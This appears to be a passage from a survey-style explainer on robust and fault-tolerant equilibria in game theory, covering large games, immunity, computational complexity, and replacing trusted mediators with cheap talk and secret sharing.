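Gradwohl and Reingold also find some resilience in large games that are neither anonymous nor λ-continuous. It cannot protect against an attacker who can pick any single player, because in the chip game one producer's switch leaves every customer with the wrong chip, however many customers there are. *Partial exposure in large games* (Gradwohl and Reingold, 2010) gives a related result for such games, in which players see what some of the others did and can then revise their own choices. As Gradwohl and Kalai describe it, if the players act independently and the observed group is random and not too large, seeing it will probably give a player little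 reason to change her mind. In the chip game, a small random group would probably not include the producer.

Yu (2018), in *Does Nash Envy Immunity?*, corrects a slip in the 2014 paper's definition of immunity. Gradwohl and Reingold's verbal definition requires that bystanders lose no more than ε, but their inequality limits bystanders' gains instead. Yu reverses the inequality and reports that the main results still hold. This is easy to see for λ-continuous games, because the limit tδ applies to both gains and losses.

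Yu also restates their limit on coalitions, giving 3tδ as the most that a member of a coalition of t + 1 players can gain. Under Yu's definition, the argument above lowers this to tδ.

### How noise hides a few deviators

The square root comes from random variation. Suppose that 10,001 people vote for A or B. Each is equally likely to prefer either candidate, votes for her favourite, and gets 1 if her candidate wins and 0 otherwise. One vote can change someone's payoff from 1 to 0, so δ is 1, the largest possible value. But a single vote changes the result only if the other 10,000 are tied, which happens about 0.8 per cent of the time.

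The number of votes for A typically varies by about 50 in either direction, which is half the square root of 10,000. A small group of arbitrary voters has little effect compared with this variation. If ten people always vote for A, a B supporter's chance of winning falls from about 50 per cent to 46. If 100 people do, it falls to 16 per cent. These 100 are only 1 per cent of voters, but they would otherwise be expected to cast 50 votes for A, so they raise the count by 50, which is as much as it typically varies.

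In an electorate a hundred times larger, the normal variation is ten times larger, so it would take about 1,000 arbitrary voters to do the same damage. If voters cared about their candidate's share of the vote rather than about winning, the game would be λ-continuous, and 100 arbitrary voters out of 10,001 would shift the average share by only half a percentage point.

Many equilibria contain no randomness of this kind, but players can add some. Peretz, Schreiber and Schulte-Geers (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Perturbed Anonymous Games*, give the example of a party where some guests want an even number of people to attend and others want an odd number. No pattern of definite choices is stable, however large the party, because any guest who dislikes the total can fix it by changing her own plans.

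Now suppose that each guest, with probability r, ignores her plan and picks at random between going and staying home. With r = 0.1 and ten other guests, one person's switch still changes the chance of an even total by 35 percentage points. With 100 other guests, the change is less than 0.003 points. The total is then almost equally likely to be odd or even whatever she does, so she has no reason to change her plans.

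The same trick works in every anonymous game, though usually less dramatically. Peretz and colleagues calculate the most that one player's switch can change another's average payoff when everyone randomises like this and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. With two actions and many players, it is approximately

(1 − r) / √(πnr(1 − r/2)).

For 10,001 players and r = 0.1, this is about 0.016. With k ≥ 3 actions, it is approximately (1 − r)√(k/(πnr)). *Playing Anonymous Games using Simple Strategies* (2016) gave an earlier result with the same dependence on n and r, but it grew as k to the power 4.5, so it was of little use in games with many actions.

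The √n guarantee follows from these formulas. Once the noise has made each player's influence small, the noisy game has an approximate equilibrium in which everyone plans a definite action. Picking at random a fraction r of the time lowers a player's payoff by at most r, so the same behaviour is also an approximate equilibrium of the original game. If r is fixed at a small value, each player's influence shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so t arbitrary players can change a payoff by at most roughly a constant times t/√n. For a fixed loss ε, t can therefore grow in proportion to √n. The arbitrary players do not have to randomise, but nearly everyone else does.

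More noise (a larger r) hides deviators better but makes the players themselves act less sensibly. Peretz and colleagues let r shrink in proportion to n to the power −1/3, which roughly balances the two effects and gets as close as possible to an exact equilibrium. But each player's influence then shrinks at that same slower rate, so the number of deviators the equilibrium can tolerate grows only as the cube root of n. For that number to grow as √n, the amount of noise must stay fixed as n increases.

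Noise can also destroy the equilibrium that people wanted to protect. If each of 100 negotiators at the bargaining table leaves by accident 1 per cent of the time, each faces a probability of only 0.37 that the other 99 all stay. The expected payoff from staying is then 0.74, compared with 1 from leaving, so everyone would rather leave. The robust equilibrium that the theorem guarantees is the one in which everybody leaves.

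### Regret after seeing what the others did

Gradwohl and Reingold's work followed earlier results by Kalai on a different source of uncertainty. Even when everyone in a large game follows the equilibrium, players don't know exactly what the others will do, because strategies may be random and preferences are private. An equilibrium is hindsight stable if players probably have little to gain by changing their choices after seeing everyone else's. More precisely, it is (ε,ρ)-stable if the probability that anyone could gain more than ε this way is at most ρ.

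In the stay-home game with 1,001 people tossing fair coins, someone would gain more than 0.05 by revising their choice only if fewer than about 450 or more than about 551 people went out. This happens about 0.13 per cent of the time, and the probability falls exponentially as the population grows.

Hindsight stability and fault tolerance both depend on each player having little influence, but the first concerns random variation in players' choices and the second concerns players who act arbitrarily. If a thousand people each toss a coin, the number of heads is usually within about 16 of 500, because the random variations largely cancel out. Fifty arbitrary players can all push the total in the same direction. In general, independent random choices by n players usually move a payoff by no more than about δ√n, while t coordinated players can move it by tδ.

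Random variation is therefore easier to withstand than an attack by a fixed fraction of the players. Azrieli and Shmaya show that if δ shrinks somewhat faster than 1/√(n log n), some outcome that an equilibrium can produce in a large enough game is an approximate equilibrium. The step-by-step argument covers a fixed fraction of arbitrary players only if δ shrinks at least as fast as 1/n.

Kalai (2002), in *Large Robust Games*, also considers changes to the rules. Players might move in sequence, see some of the earlier choices, talk, make commitments or revise their decisions. An equilibrium is structurally robust (the draft's term is "extensively robust") if it remains an equilibrium under all such changes. Kalai proves that all equilibria of large games are approximately structurally robust if players' types (what each player privately knows about her own preferences) are independent and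 payoffs depend smoothly on how many people of each type take each action.

In Kalai's example, each player buys computer I or computer M and is equally likely to prefer either. She gets 0.1 for buying her favourite, plus 0.9 times the proportion of others who buy the same computer as she does. If there are two players and both plan to buy their favourite, the second will want to switch if she sees that the first bought the other computer, since matching is worth 0.9 and her favourite only 0.1. With many players, about half will buy each computer, so even a player who sees the others' purchases can rarely gain enough by switching to make up for losing the 0.1.

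In the example, buying one's favourite also remains an equilibrium when some players act arbitrarily. Suppose that t of the 1,001 players always buy I. For someone who prefers M, the payoff from matching others is then higher for I by 0.9 × t/1,000 on average. This is less than 0.1 as long as t is at most 111, so buying one's favourite is exactly 111-fault-tolerant. In general, if a player loses at least g by leaving an equilibrium, she has no reason to leave as long as t is at most g/(2δ). This formula guarantees tolerance of only 55 arbitrary players here, because it assumes the worst case, in which each of them would otherwise have bought M for certain.

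Structural robustness does not by itself cover arbitrary players. It allows almost any change to the rules, but it still assumes that the other original players choose as the equilibrium prescribes. Leaked information is harmless in Kalai's theorem because it is about players who are behaving as expected.

### Where a few players still decide everything

The guarantee for λ-continuous games fails when one person's switch can have a large effect, and adding players doesn't always remove such effects. At the bargaining table, one departure lowers the payoff of everyone who stays by 2, however many negotiators there are. Similarly, one departure makes any project fail if it has exactly the number of people it needs, however large that number is. Gradwohl and Kalai note that even the stay-home game becomes sensitive if someone's enjoyment of going out changes sharply at a particular crowd size.

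However, a threshold is dangerous only when play is close to it. If an election stands at 8,000 votes to 2,001, 3,000 of the winner's supporters have to switch before the result changes. The Lipschitz constant is the same as in a near-tie, because it takes the worst case over all situations, including those far from the equilibrium. *Fault Tolerant Equilibria in Anonymous Games* (2020) similarly concludes that faulty players can strongly affect other people's best responses away from an equilibrium, even in games whose equilibria tolerate many faults. Assessing a real system therefore requires knowing how far its usual state is from the nearest threshold.

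Networks can also concentrate the harm on a few people. Suppose that in the stay-home game people care only about how many of their ten neighbours are out. One neighbour's switch then changes the payoff of going out by 0.1, whatever the size of the population. Fifty people who always go out could make up all the neighbours of five others, whose payoff from going out would then be 0 instead of 0.5. The average harm across the population is about the same as when everyone mixes with everyone, but these five bear much more of it.

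A well-connected player can do more harm. If half of everybody's payoff depends on one central hub, then δ is at least half of the payoff range, and a single arbitrary player at the hub can change everybody's payoff by that much. Azrieli and Shmaya's results still apply to networks in which each player responds smoothly to a large share of the population, but they don't limit the harm to players with only a handful of contacts.

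The scale of the payoffs also matters, because theorems about large games usually put payoffs between 0 and 1, which makes ε a fraction of the full range. In a workshop with 101 people, payoffs run from −500, when everyone smashes, to 1, when everyone works. Five smashers lower a worker's payoff from 1 to −24, a loss of only 5 per cent of that range. A guarantee in terms of ε is therefore useful only if ε is small compared with what people normally expect to receive.

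### When players share a cause

Kalai's theorem and the √n argument depend on the players' choices varying independently. Gradwohl and Kalai use the example of a television programme to show what can go wrong when they don't. The programme is equally likely to be good or bad. Each player has a two-thirds chance of being a "discriminating" viewer, who knows its quality and goes out only if it is bad. The rest don't care about the programme and play the ordinary stay-home game with h = 0.5.

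About two-thirds of the population goes out if the programme is bad and stays home if it is good. If the indifferent players toss coins, the fraction of people out will be about 5/6 or 1/6, never near 1/2. In either case, about half of the indifferent players could each have gained about 1/3 by choosing differently, so hindsight stability fails completely, however many players there are.

The limit of tδ on the harm arbitrary players can do still holds in this game, because t switches change the crowd by at most t people. The correlation makes the crowd hard to predict, but it does so even when everyone follows the equilibrium.

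The √n argument is more vulnerable to correlation. It relies on independent random choices to spread out the total, which masks a deviator's effect. If everyone's choice depends on one public signal, the total may take only a few values, and the effect may no longer be masked. Correlation also matters for estimating t. If a software fault or rumour can affect a tenth of the players at once, a limit based on a handful of independent failures will not apply.

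Repetition can reduce the first problem. Gradwohl and Kalai describe work by Kalai and Eran Shmaya in which the same people play every day and their types stay fixed. If the programme is a series whose quality changes little, players learn from past crowds how many people will be out, and they come to have little regret about their choices.

### Repeated play and very large populations

Repetition can also make a few players far more destructive. In a repeated game, cooperation usually depends on the threat that others will punish anyone who cheats, so one action today can change what many players do later. Even if δ is tiny in each round, it may be large for the game as a whole.

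Sugaya and Wolitzky, in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, study anonymous repeated games in which some players may be "commitment types", who always take the same action. They prove that cooperation is impossible in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with anonymous random matching if the probability distribution of the number of commitment types is smooth enough. Roughly, smoothness means that one more commitment type would be hard to notice. A rational player can then behave like a commitment type without much changing what the others see, so the noise that protects players from one another's mistakes can also prevent them from reliably punishing her.

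Most recent theory of very large populations considers only one player deviating at a time. Mean-field game theory replaces a player's many opponents with the distribution of the whole population, which makes the calculations much easier. Researchers then need to show that the resulting strategy is still an approximate equilibrium when the number of players is large but finite. Earlier results mostly showed that the gain from deviating alone is small on average. *On Approximate Nash Equilibria in Mean Field Games* (Diete and Touzi, 2026) shows that this gain can be kept small for every player and every starting position.

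Two other 2026 papers use the word "robust", but they too consider only one player leaving the equilibrium. *Stationary Robust Mean-Field Games under Model Mismatches* (Wang, 2026) protects players against errors in their model of how the environment changes. *Robust mean-field games under entropy-based uncertainty* (2026) lets an adversarial "Nature" choose among possible probabilities, and shows that a player who deviates alone can reduce her loss only modestly.

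In a one-shot game with a small δ, the step-by-step argument extends such results from one deviator to t. The argument may not hold in games that unfold over time. Wang points out that a small departure from the model can change one agent's behaviour, which changes the environment for others, whose responses change it further. A limit on each person's immediate influence does not limit this feedback.

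*Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (2026) does consider groups but, like resilience, tests whether their members gain. That test would not detect a group willing to lose money to hurt everyone else.

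## Do fully robust equilibria exist, and can they be computed?

In 1950 John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium, as long as players may randomise. A fault-tolerant or immune equilibrium is not guaranteed to exist. In large games where each player has little influence, equilibria are approximately fault tolerant and immune. But there may be no equilibrium in which a player loses nothing when others misbehave.

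### A game with no immune equilibrium

Yu gives a two-player example. Each player goes to the movies or goes shopping, and each cell shows the row player's payoff first.

| | Movie | Shopping |
|---|---|---|
| Movie | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Shopping | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

A player's payoff is 1 higher from going to the movies than from going shopping, whatever the other player does, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to go to the movies. If one of them goes shopping instead, the other's payoff falls from 4 to 1, so the game has no immune Nash equilibrium. The game is a small version of the workshop example, since a player who leaves the equilibrium loses 1 and lowers the other player's payoff by 3.

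The game does have an immune profile, in which both players go shopping. Each gets 0, and a switch by the other can only raise this to 3. To prove that every two-player game has an immune profile, Yu gives each player the new goal of making the other's payoff as low as possible. By Nash's theorem, the game with these goals has a Nash equilibrium. At that equilibrium, neither player can lower the other's payoff by switching, so the profile is immune in the original game. Such a profile may be safe only because each player is already doing the other as much harm as possible, as in the shopping example.

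Nash equilibria always exist, and so do immune profiles in two-player games, but in a profile that is both, each player's strategy must be the best for her and also the worst for the other player. These requirements conflict in the movies example, but they coincide in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. Every Nash equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game is therefore immune.

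The two demands also determine what an immune Nash equilibrium can pay. If σ is such an equilibrium and j is player i's opponent, then for all alternative strategies τ of j and ρ of i,

uᵢ(σ[j→τ]) ≥ uᵢ(σ) ≥ uᵢ(σ[i→ρ]).

The first inequality means that player i's strategy guarantees her at least uᵢ(σ), and the second means that her opponent's strategy holds her to at most uᵢ(σ). Her payoff is therefore her maximin value, the most she can guarantee herself against someone who only wants to hurt her. In the movie game that value is 1, but the payoff in the only equilibrium is 4.

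If both players get 3 when they both go shopping, and nothing else changes, a player who goes shopping gets 3 whatever the other does. Both going shopping is then an immune Nash equilibrium. Both going to the movies is still an equilibrium and gives each player 4, so each gets 1 less in the immune equilibrium.

### Why more players make it harder

With three players, even an immune profile may not exist. Suppose Ann must give a coin to either Bob or Carol. If she plans to give it to Bob, she can hurt him by giving it to Carol instead, and vice versa. If she plans to choose at random, she can still hurt either one by giving the coin to the other. So no profile is 1-immune, whatever Ann prefers. The best she can do is choose with equal probability, so that neither can lose more than half a coin on average.

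Resilience adds another conflict. Suppose that a profile is 1-immune and also 2-resilient in the strong sense, where no member of a coalition may gain. If one player deviates, immunity means that nobody else's payoff may fall. Resilience means that nobody else's payoff may rise, because the player who gained could have been in a coalition with the deviator while keeping her own strategy unchanged. One player's deviation must therefore leave everyone else's payoff unchanged. By the same argument, if a profile is t-immune and (t + 1)-resilient, t deviators cannot affect anyone else's payoff. Everyone leaving the bargaining table meets this condition, since a person who leaves gets 1 whatever the others do, but most situations in which people depend on each other do not.

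*Gamu Blue* gives an example of this conflict in a well-designed scheme. A boss pays three contractors to run the same computation. They can do it properly or use a cheaper method that is right half the time. If the answers differ, the boss fines the lazy contractors and pays the diligent ones a bounty. With the paper's numbers, a diligent contractor earns 10 if everybody is diligent and an average of 20 if anybody is lazy. Diligence is a dominant strategy, and nobody can lower a diligent contractor's payoff.

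Yet the scheme is not 2-resilient in the strong sense, because one contractor can be lazy so that a partner collects the bounty. The partner's payoff rises from 10 to 20, while the lazy contractor's falls from 10 to −16.25. Two contractors who share their earnings would not do this, since their total falls from 20 to 3.75. The strong definition therefore rules out a profile that seems good enough for most purposes.

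Exact fault tolerance can also be impossible. Suppose three drivers choose between two roads, and each wants as few others as possible on her own road. If driver 1 knows that driver 3 will take road A, but driver 2 could do anything, only road B is optimal for driver 1 whatever driver 2 does. If driver 3 randomises, neither road is optimal for driver 1 in every case, and nor is any mix of the two. The same reasoning applies to every driver, so in a 1-fault-tolerant equilibrium each would have to take the opposite road from both of the others. This is impossible because, with only two roads, at least two of the three drivers must share one.

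Vasal and Berry, in *Fault Tolerant Equilibria in Anonymous Games*, also use this game to show that tolerant equilibria may not exist. But they define tolerance differently, by fixing in advance which players may be faulty. Under that definition the game does have a tolerant equilibrium, because the impossibility depends on not knowing which driver is faulty. If only driver 3 can be faulty, drivers 1 and 2 can take different roads, and neither will have a reason to switch.

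### Adapting Nash's proof

A short proof of Nash's theorem maps each strategy profile to the sets of players' best responses to what the others are doing. An equilibrium is a fixed point of this map, because everyone is already playing a best response. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists if the sets of best responses are never empty and meet some conditions on their shape and continuity.

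Vasal and Berry ask when the same proof works with t faulty players. They replace a player's best responses with her tolerant best responses, which are the strategies that are optimal whatever the faulty players do. If σ is the behaviour of the reliable players and τ that of the faulty ones, these are

BRᵢᵗ(σ) = ⋂ BRᵢ(σ, τ),

where the intersection runs over every possible τ. A fixed point is now a t-tolerant equilibrium. Taking the intersection preserves everything that Kakutani's theorem needs except that the result may be empty. So a tolerant equilibrium exists if every reliable player has at least one tolerant best response to every profile of the reliable players.

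That condition is very demanding. In one of their examples, players choose among three actions, and a player gets 1 if her action is the most popular, or tied for most popular, among the other players. With six players, everyone choosing the same action is an equilibrium that tolerates two faulty players. But suppose only one player is faulty, and four of the five reliable players split evenly between actions 1 and 2. The faulty player can then make either action the most popular, so the fifth reliable player has no strategy that is optimal in both cases. The theorem therefore does not apply to this game, even though it has a tolerant equilibrium.

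Being close to dominance does not help either. Suppose each player chooses A or B and gets 1 for matching at least one other player. The equilibrium where everyone chooses A holds even if all but two players are faulty. But if the two reliable players randomise, the faulty players can make A the better choice by all playing A, or make B better by all playing B.

Vasal and Berry therefore also prove a local version, which needs tolerant best responses only within some region around the equilibrium. Suppose a player's payoff is the number of people who choose the same action as she does, and that 10 out of 101 players are faulty. Choosing A is then optimal for a reliable player, whatever the faulty players do, as long as she expects at least 50 of the 90 other reliable players to choose A. With 50 faulty players, she must expect all 50 of the other reliable players to choose A. The region is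 then a single profile, which is easier to check directly than with a fixed-point theorem.

### How hard is it to find one?

A solution can be hard to find even when it is known to exist. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in the class PPAD. This class consists of search problems in which a solution must exist because a path with one known end must have another, although following the path may take exponentially many steps. No known algorithm solves PPAD-complete problems in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size.

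Yu shows that finding an immune profile in a two-player game is also PPAD-complete. The trick of giving players the goal of hurting each other can also be used to turn the problem of finding a Nash equilibrium into that of finding an immune profile, so a fast method for the second would solve the first quickly too.

The same trick carries over results about approximate equilibria. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the best polynomial-time algorithm listed in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) finds a two-player profile in which neither player can gain more than about 0.31 by switching. It can therefore also find a profile in which neither can lower the other's payoff by more than about 0.31, which is still almost a third of the full range. For any smaller fixed loss, known algorithms take quasipolynomial time,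 which grows somewhat faster than any polynomial.

Yu proves that in a two-player game, it takes only polynomial time to decide whether an immune Nash equilibrium exists and to find one if it does. Requiring immunity as well as equilibrium makes the search easier by ruling out most of the candidates. *Gamu Blue* concludes that computing resilient profiles is PPAD-complete because they are also Nash equilibria, but this doesn't follow, since an extra condition can make a search easier.

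The method uses the fact that such an equilibrium must give both players exactly their maximin values. Each player's maximin value is the value of a zero-sum game in which she tries to raise her payoff and her opponent tries to lower it. Linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, solves both games quickly and gives the values, v₁ and v₂. Player 1 needs a strategy that guarantees her at least v₁ and holds player 2 to at most v₂, and player 2 needs the same with the roles swapped. These conditions are all linear inequalities, so a computer can quickly check whether such strategies exist.

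In the movie game, v₁ and v₂ are both 1. A player can guarantee a payoff of 1 only by going to the movies, and can limit the other player's payoff to 1 only by going shopping. No strategy does both, so the game has no immune Nash equilibrium.

Weakening the requirement can make the problem harder. Yu also considers envious players, who will switch strategies if their own payoff would rise by more than the other player's, or fall by less. Every immune Nash equilibrium is envy-proof, but deciding whether a game has an envy-proof Nash equilibrium is NP-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly.

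Yu's fast method does not extend directly to three or more players, because payoffs then depend on products of several players' probabilities, so the inequalities are no longer linear. Even checking a given profile can take a long time. *Gamu Blue*, which considers only strategies without randomisation, checks a profile by trying every group of deviators and every combination of their actions. For n players and S possible combinations of actions, the number of steps grows as 2ⁿ × S × n. With 12 players and two actions each, this is about 200 million steps.

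### Games that go on for a long time

Many systems involve more than one move. Brenguier (2016), in *Robust Equilibria in Mean-Payoff Games*, studies games with a finite number of states. At each step all players act at once, and their actions determine the next state. A player's payoff is her average reward over an infinite run.

One of his examples is a file server that keeps its connected clients in a table with two places. The programmer makes two design decisions, each with two options. In three of the four resulting programs, a client can get ahead of the other by reconnecting at the right moment, so the intended behaviour is not even a Nash equilibrium. An automatic test for robustness could help find such faults before anyone runs the server.

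Brenguier turns the search for a robust profile into a game between two new players, Eve and Adam. At each step, Eve proposes an action for every original player, and Adam then decides what they all do. Any player whose action Adam changes joins a permanent list of deviators. While this list is short, Eve must ensure that the players on it do not gain and that no one else is harmed by more than an allowed amount. While it has fewer than k names, no player may gain, since anyone could belong to the coalition without having deviated. If players do not randomise, robust profiles correspond exactly to winning strategies for Eve.

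The new game can be exponentially larger than the original because it tracks every possible list. But names never leave the list, so an algorithm can process one list at a time and reuse its memory. Brenguier uses this to show that deciding whether a robust profile exists is PSPACE-complete. The problem can be solved with polynomial memory, though it may take exponential time, and it is as hard as any other problem solvable with polynomial memory.

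If players may randomise but must ignore the past, the problem is still solvable, although the known method may need exponential memory. If they may both randomise and remember the past, no algorithm can solve every case, even with three players. This last result already holds for k = 1 and t = 0, where the question is only whether a Nash equilibrium exists, so it is not caused by the robustness requirement.

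### Making the incentive to deviate as small as possible

A designer who cannot have an exactly robust equilibrium may be able to change the game, for example by adding a trusted mediator, or may accept a weaker guarantee. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar take the second approach in *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (April 2026). They look for behaviour that minimises the largest gain any coalition can make, rather than requiring that no coalition can gain. They measure a coalition's gain as the average over its members, as if the members could share their winnings, and call a solution a minimum average-strong equilibrium. They also let the players coordinate through a shared random signal.

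Such a solution always exists, because the largest gain varies continuously with the probabilities and so must reach a minimum. Take a prisoner's dilemma in which both players get 0.6 if they cooperate and 0.2 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and the other player gets 0. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, but the players can gain 0.4 each by both switching to cooperation. In the solution that Liu and colleagues find, a coin toss decides who cooperates and who defects, and each player gets 0.5 on average. A player who always defects instead gets 0.6 on average, and each player also gets 0.6 if both agree to cooperate, so no coalition can gain more than 0.1 per member.

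Computing these solutions is NP-hard in general, even if no more than one player can deviate. The difficulty depends on who affects whom. Liu and colleagues draw a graph that connects two players whenever both can affect the same person's payoff. The treewidth of this graph measures how far it is from being a tree. It is 1 for a tree with at least one connection and N − 1 if all N players are connected to each other. If each player has A actions, the running time of their algorithm grows as A^(treewidth + 1).

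Suppose 100 players each have two actions. If they stand in a line and each player's payoff depends only on her own action and the next person's, the treewidth is 1 and this factor is 2² = 4. If each player's payoff depends on everyone's actions, the factor is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. The running time also grows with the number of coalitions considered. A group of 100 players contains 5,050 coalitions of one or two players, and about 10³⁰ coalitions if all sizes are counted.

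Liu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better, assuming the strong exponential time hypothesis. This hypothesis concerns satisfiability, the problem of finding true or false values that make a logical formula true. In October 2026, new algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic disproved its usual version, which limits the length of the formula's clauses. But Liu and colleagues state the hypothesis without that limit. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) reports that this version is still open.

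The method measures what deviators gain but not how they affect everyone else. In the prisoner's dilemma, if one player ignores the coin and always defects, she gains only 0.1, but the other player's average payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.1. Mutual defection gives each player 0.2, but it is immune, because a player who defects gets at least 0.2 whatever the other does. The new solution is therefore better for two players who trust each other to follow the coin, but worse for a player who thinks the other might do anything.

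A thesis on games played on graphs, *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026), studies a condition that does take harm into account. In a strong secure equilibrium, no coalition can harm an outsider without harming at least one of its own members. This is easier to satisfy than immunity, but it protects people only from attackers who are unwilling to take a loss. In the workshop, the outcome where everyone works meets the condition because a smasher always loses 1, but she can still make every other worker lose 5.

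## Can communication or a trusted mediator protect an equilibrium?

Some games with no robust equilibrium gain one if the players can first consult a mediator, a trusted party that receives private messages from them and recommends actions. Trusted mediators are hard to find on the internet, so Abraham and colleagues asked in 2006 when players can get the same protection by talking among themselves.

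They compare three games. In the underlying game, each player has some private information, called her type, and all players choose their actions at the same time. In the mediator game, the players exchange messages with a mediator before they choose. In the cheap-talk game, they send messages to each other instead, and these messages don't commit anyone to an action. In all three games, payoffs depend only on the types and the final actions, so messages don't affect payoffs directly.

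A cheap-talk profile implements a mediator profile if both lead to the same actions with the same probabilities for every combination of types. The goal is to find such a cheap-talk profile that is also (k,t)-robust in the fuller sense, meaning that t arbitrary players cannot hurt anyone else and k other players cannot gain even with the t players' help.

### Byzantine agreement with and without a mediator

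In the Byzantine agreement problem, a general prefers to attack or to retreat, and some participants, perhaps including the general, may be traitors. All loyal soldiers must make the same decision, and if the general is loyal, it must be the one he prefers. As Halpern points out, this is trivial with a mediator. The general tells his preference to the mediator, who passes it on to everyone. A traitorous general cannot send different orders to different soldiers, and traitorous soldiers cannot interfere with the order the others receive. If loyal participants care only about meeting the two conditions, following the mediator is immune to any number of traitors.

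Without a mediator, one traitor among three participants can be enough to prevent agreement. Suppose the general tells Ann to attack, but Ben tells her that the general ordered him to retreat. Ann cannot tell which of them is lying, so she must attack in case the general is loyal. By the same reasoning, Ben must retreat if the general tells him to retreat and Ann reports an order to attack. A traitorous general can therefore make one attack and the other retreat by giving them different orders. Further rounds of messages don't help, and unless the participants can sign their messages, agreement is impossible whenever a third or more of them may be traitors.

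A mediator cannot protect every equilibrium, because it only gives advice. In the workshop, a smasher can ignore the advice and still lower everyone else's payoff by 5. At the bargaining table, someone can promise the mediator to stay and then leave. The theorems about replacing a mediator therefore assume that the game with the mediator already has a robust equilibrium. A mediator does help when players might otherwise act on missing or conflicting information.

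### How many players it takes to replace the mediator

Abraham and colleagues worked out in 2007 how many players are enough, depending on what else the players have available. The last column gives the smallest number of players needed when there are one rational deviator and two arbitrary players.

| Number of players | What else the players need | Quality of the result | Minimum for k = 1, t = 2 |
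|---|---|---|---|
| More than 3k + 3t | Nothing, not even knowledge of one another's payoffs | Exact | 10 |
| More than 2k + 3t | Known payoffs and a punishment strategy | Exact | 9 |
| More than 2k + 2t | Broadcast | Approximate | 7 |
| More than k + 3t | Cryptography | Approximate | 8 |
| More than k + t | Cryptography and a public-key infrastructure | Approximate | 4 |

Broadcast is a channel on which everyone receives the same message, so a liar cannot tell different people different things. Cryptography here assumes that the players have too little computing power to break one another's codes. A public-key infrastructure is a trusted directory that lets them check who signed a message. With signatures, Ben could not forge an order from the general, and a general who signed two conflicting orders would reveal his own dishonesty. In an approximate result, deviators can gain at most ε,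 and the designer may choose any ε above zero.

The formal theorem for k + 3t also assumes a punishment strategy. According to the paper's introduction, the result holds without one, and a punishment strategy only keeps the running time from growing as ε shrinks. The introduction's version is plausible because, as the paper explains, a group of more than k + 3t players can essentially set up its own public-key infrastructure.

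Abraham and colleagues also prove that the first four thresholds cannot be lowered in general. With k = 1 and t = 2, for example, there is a nine-player game with a robust mediator equilibrium that cheap talk cannot reproduce without a punishment strategy. Not every nine-player game is this difficult, since nine players who all plan to leave the bargaining table need neither a mediator nor communication.

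All of these methods still require some trust. They assume that players can send one another messages that nobody intercepts, and the last one replaces trust in a mediator with trust in whoever runs the directory. Abraham and colleagues argue that people whose alliances keep changing may find this easier than agreeing on a mediator.

### Calculating with a shared secret

The positive results use secret sharing, which splits a number into pieces that reveal it only when enough of them are combined. In Adi Shamir's scheme, a dealer who wants to share the number 7 picks a random line with height 7 at x = 0, such as 7 + 3x. Player 1 receives the height at x = 1, which is 10, player 2 receives the height at x = 2, which is 13, and so on. Any two players can reconstruct the line and read off the secret, but one player alone cannot. Real schemes keep only the remainder after dividing by a prime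 number, so that a single share reveals nothing about the secret. To keep the secret from a group of d players, the dealer uses a polynomial of degree d, which takes d + 1 shares to reconstruct.

Players can also calculate with shares. If Ann and Ben each share a number and every player adds the two shares she holds, the results are shares of the sum. Multiplication is possible too, but takes more work. The group can therefore carry out the mediator's whole calculation without anyone seeing the private information that goes into it. At the end, each player receives the shares of her own recommendation and combines them.

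Deviators may send false shares. The others can still recover a polynomial of degree d from n shares, of which e are false, if

n ≥ d + 1 + 2e.

All k + t deviators may pool what they know, so the polynomial's degree d must be at least k + t. All of them may also lie, so the number of false shares e can be as high as k + t. Recovering the polynomial despite e false shares requires d + 1 + 2e shares, so n ≥ 3(k + t) + 1. With k = 1 and t = 2, the polynomial has degree 3, and the group needs 4 + 2 × 3 = 10 shares.

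Michael Ben-Or, Shafi Goldwasser and Avi Wigderson published a protocol of this kind in 1988 without considering payoffs. Abraham and colleagues note that it essentially proves the 3k + 3t result. The protocol works whatever the deviators do, so its designer doesn't need to know what they want.

### Why a rational player would hand over her share

With fewer players, the group may need shares from people who would rather withhold them. Suppose each player wants to learn a secret but would prefer that the others not learn it. If learning the secret requires every share, a player who collects the others' shares and withholds her own will be the only one to learn it.

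In the 2006 solution by Abraham and colleagues, players can't tell in advance in which round they would gain by withholding a share. Each round, they receive new shares, which encode the real secret with probability α and otherwise encode zero, a value the secret never takes. They find out which only when they pool the shares. If anyone withholds a share, everyone stops for good.

Suppose a player gets 1 if everybody learns the secret, 3 if only she does, and 0 if nobody does. Withholding gives her 3 with probability α and 0 otherwise, so she has no reason to withhold if α is at most 1/3. With α = 1/3, the group needs three rounds on average.

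The designer has to know the payoffs to choose α. The number of rounds also cannot have a fixed maximum, because nothing would deter a player from withholding in the last possible round. Abraham and colleagues used this idea to prove that no protocol with a fixed maximum length works for every game when n is at most 3k + 3t, even if the game has a punishment strategy. Elchanan Ben-Porath had proposed such a protocol for three players in 2003. His theorem was correct, but his protocol could not work in general.

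Stopping for good is one kind of punishment. In general, a profile ρ of the underlying game is an m-punishment strategy for an equilibrium σ if, for every group K of at most m players, every joint strategy φ of that group, and every member i of it,

uᵢ(ρ[K→φ]) < uᵢ(σ).

If everyone outside K carries out the punishment, every member of K is worse off than in the equilibrium, whatever K does. When there are more than 2k + 3t players, replacing the mediator requires a punishment strategy with m = k + t. At the bargaining table, if someone disrupts the equilibrium in which everybody stays, the others can punish them by leaving, because the disrupter then gets at most 1 instead of 2. The equilibrium in which everybody leaves has no punishment strategy, because a player can always get 1 by leaving.

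If t players could carry out a punishment, t arbitrary players could do so without provocation, and the equilibrium would not be immune. Punishment must therefore take more than t players, which requires more than k + 2t players in total.

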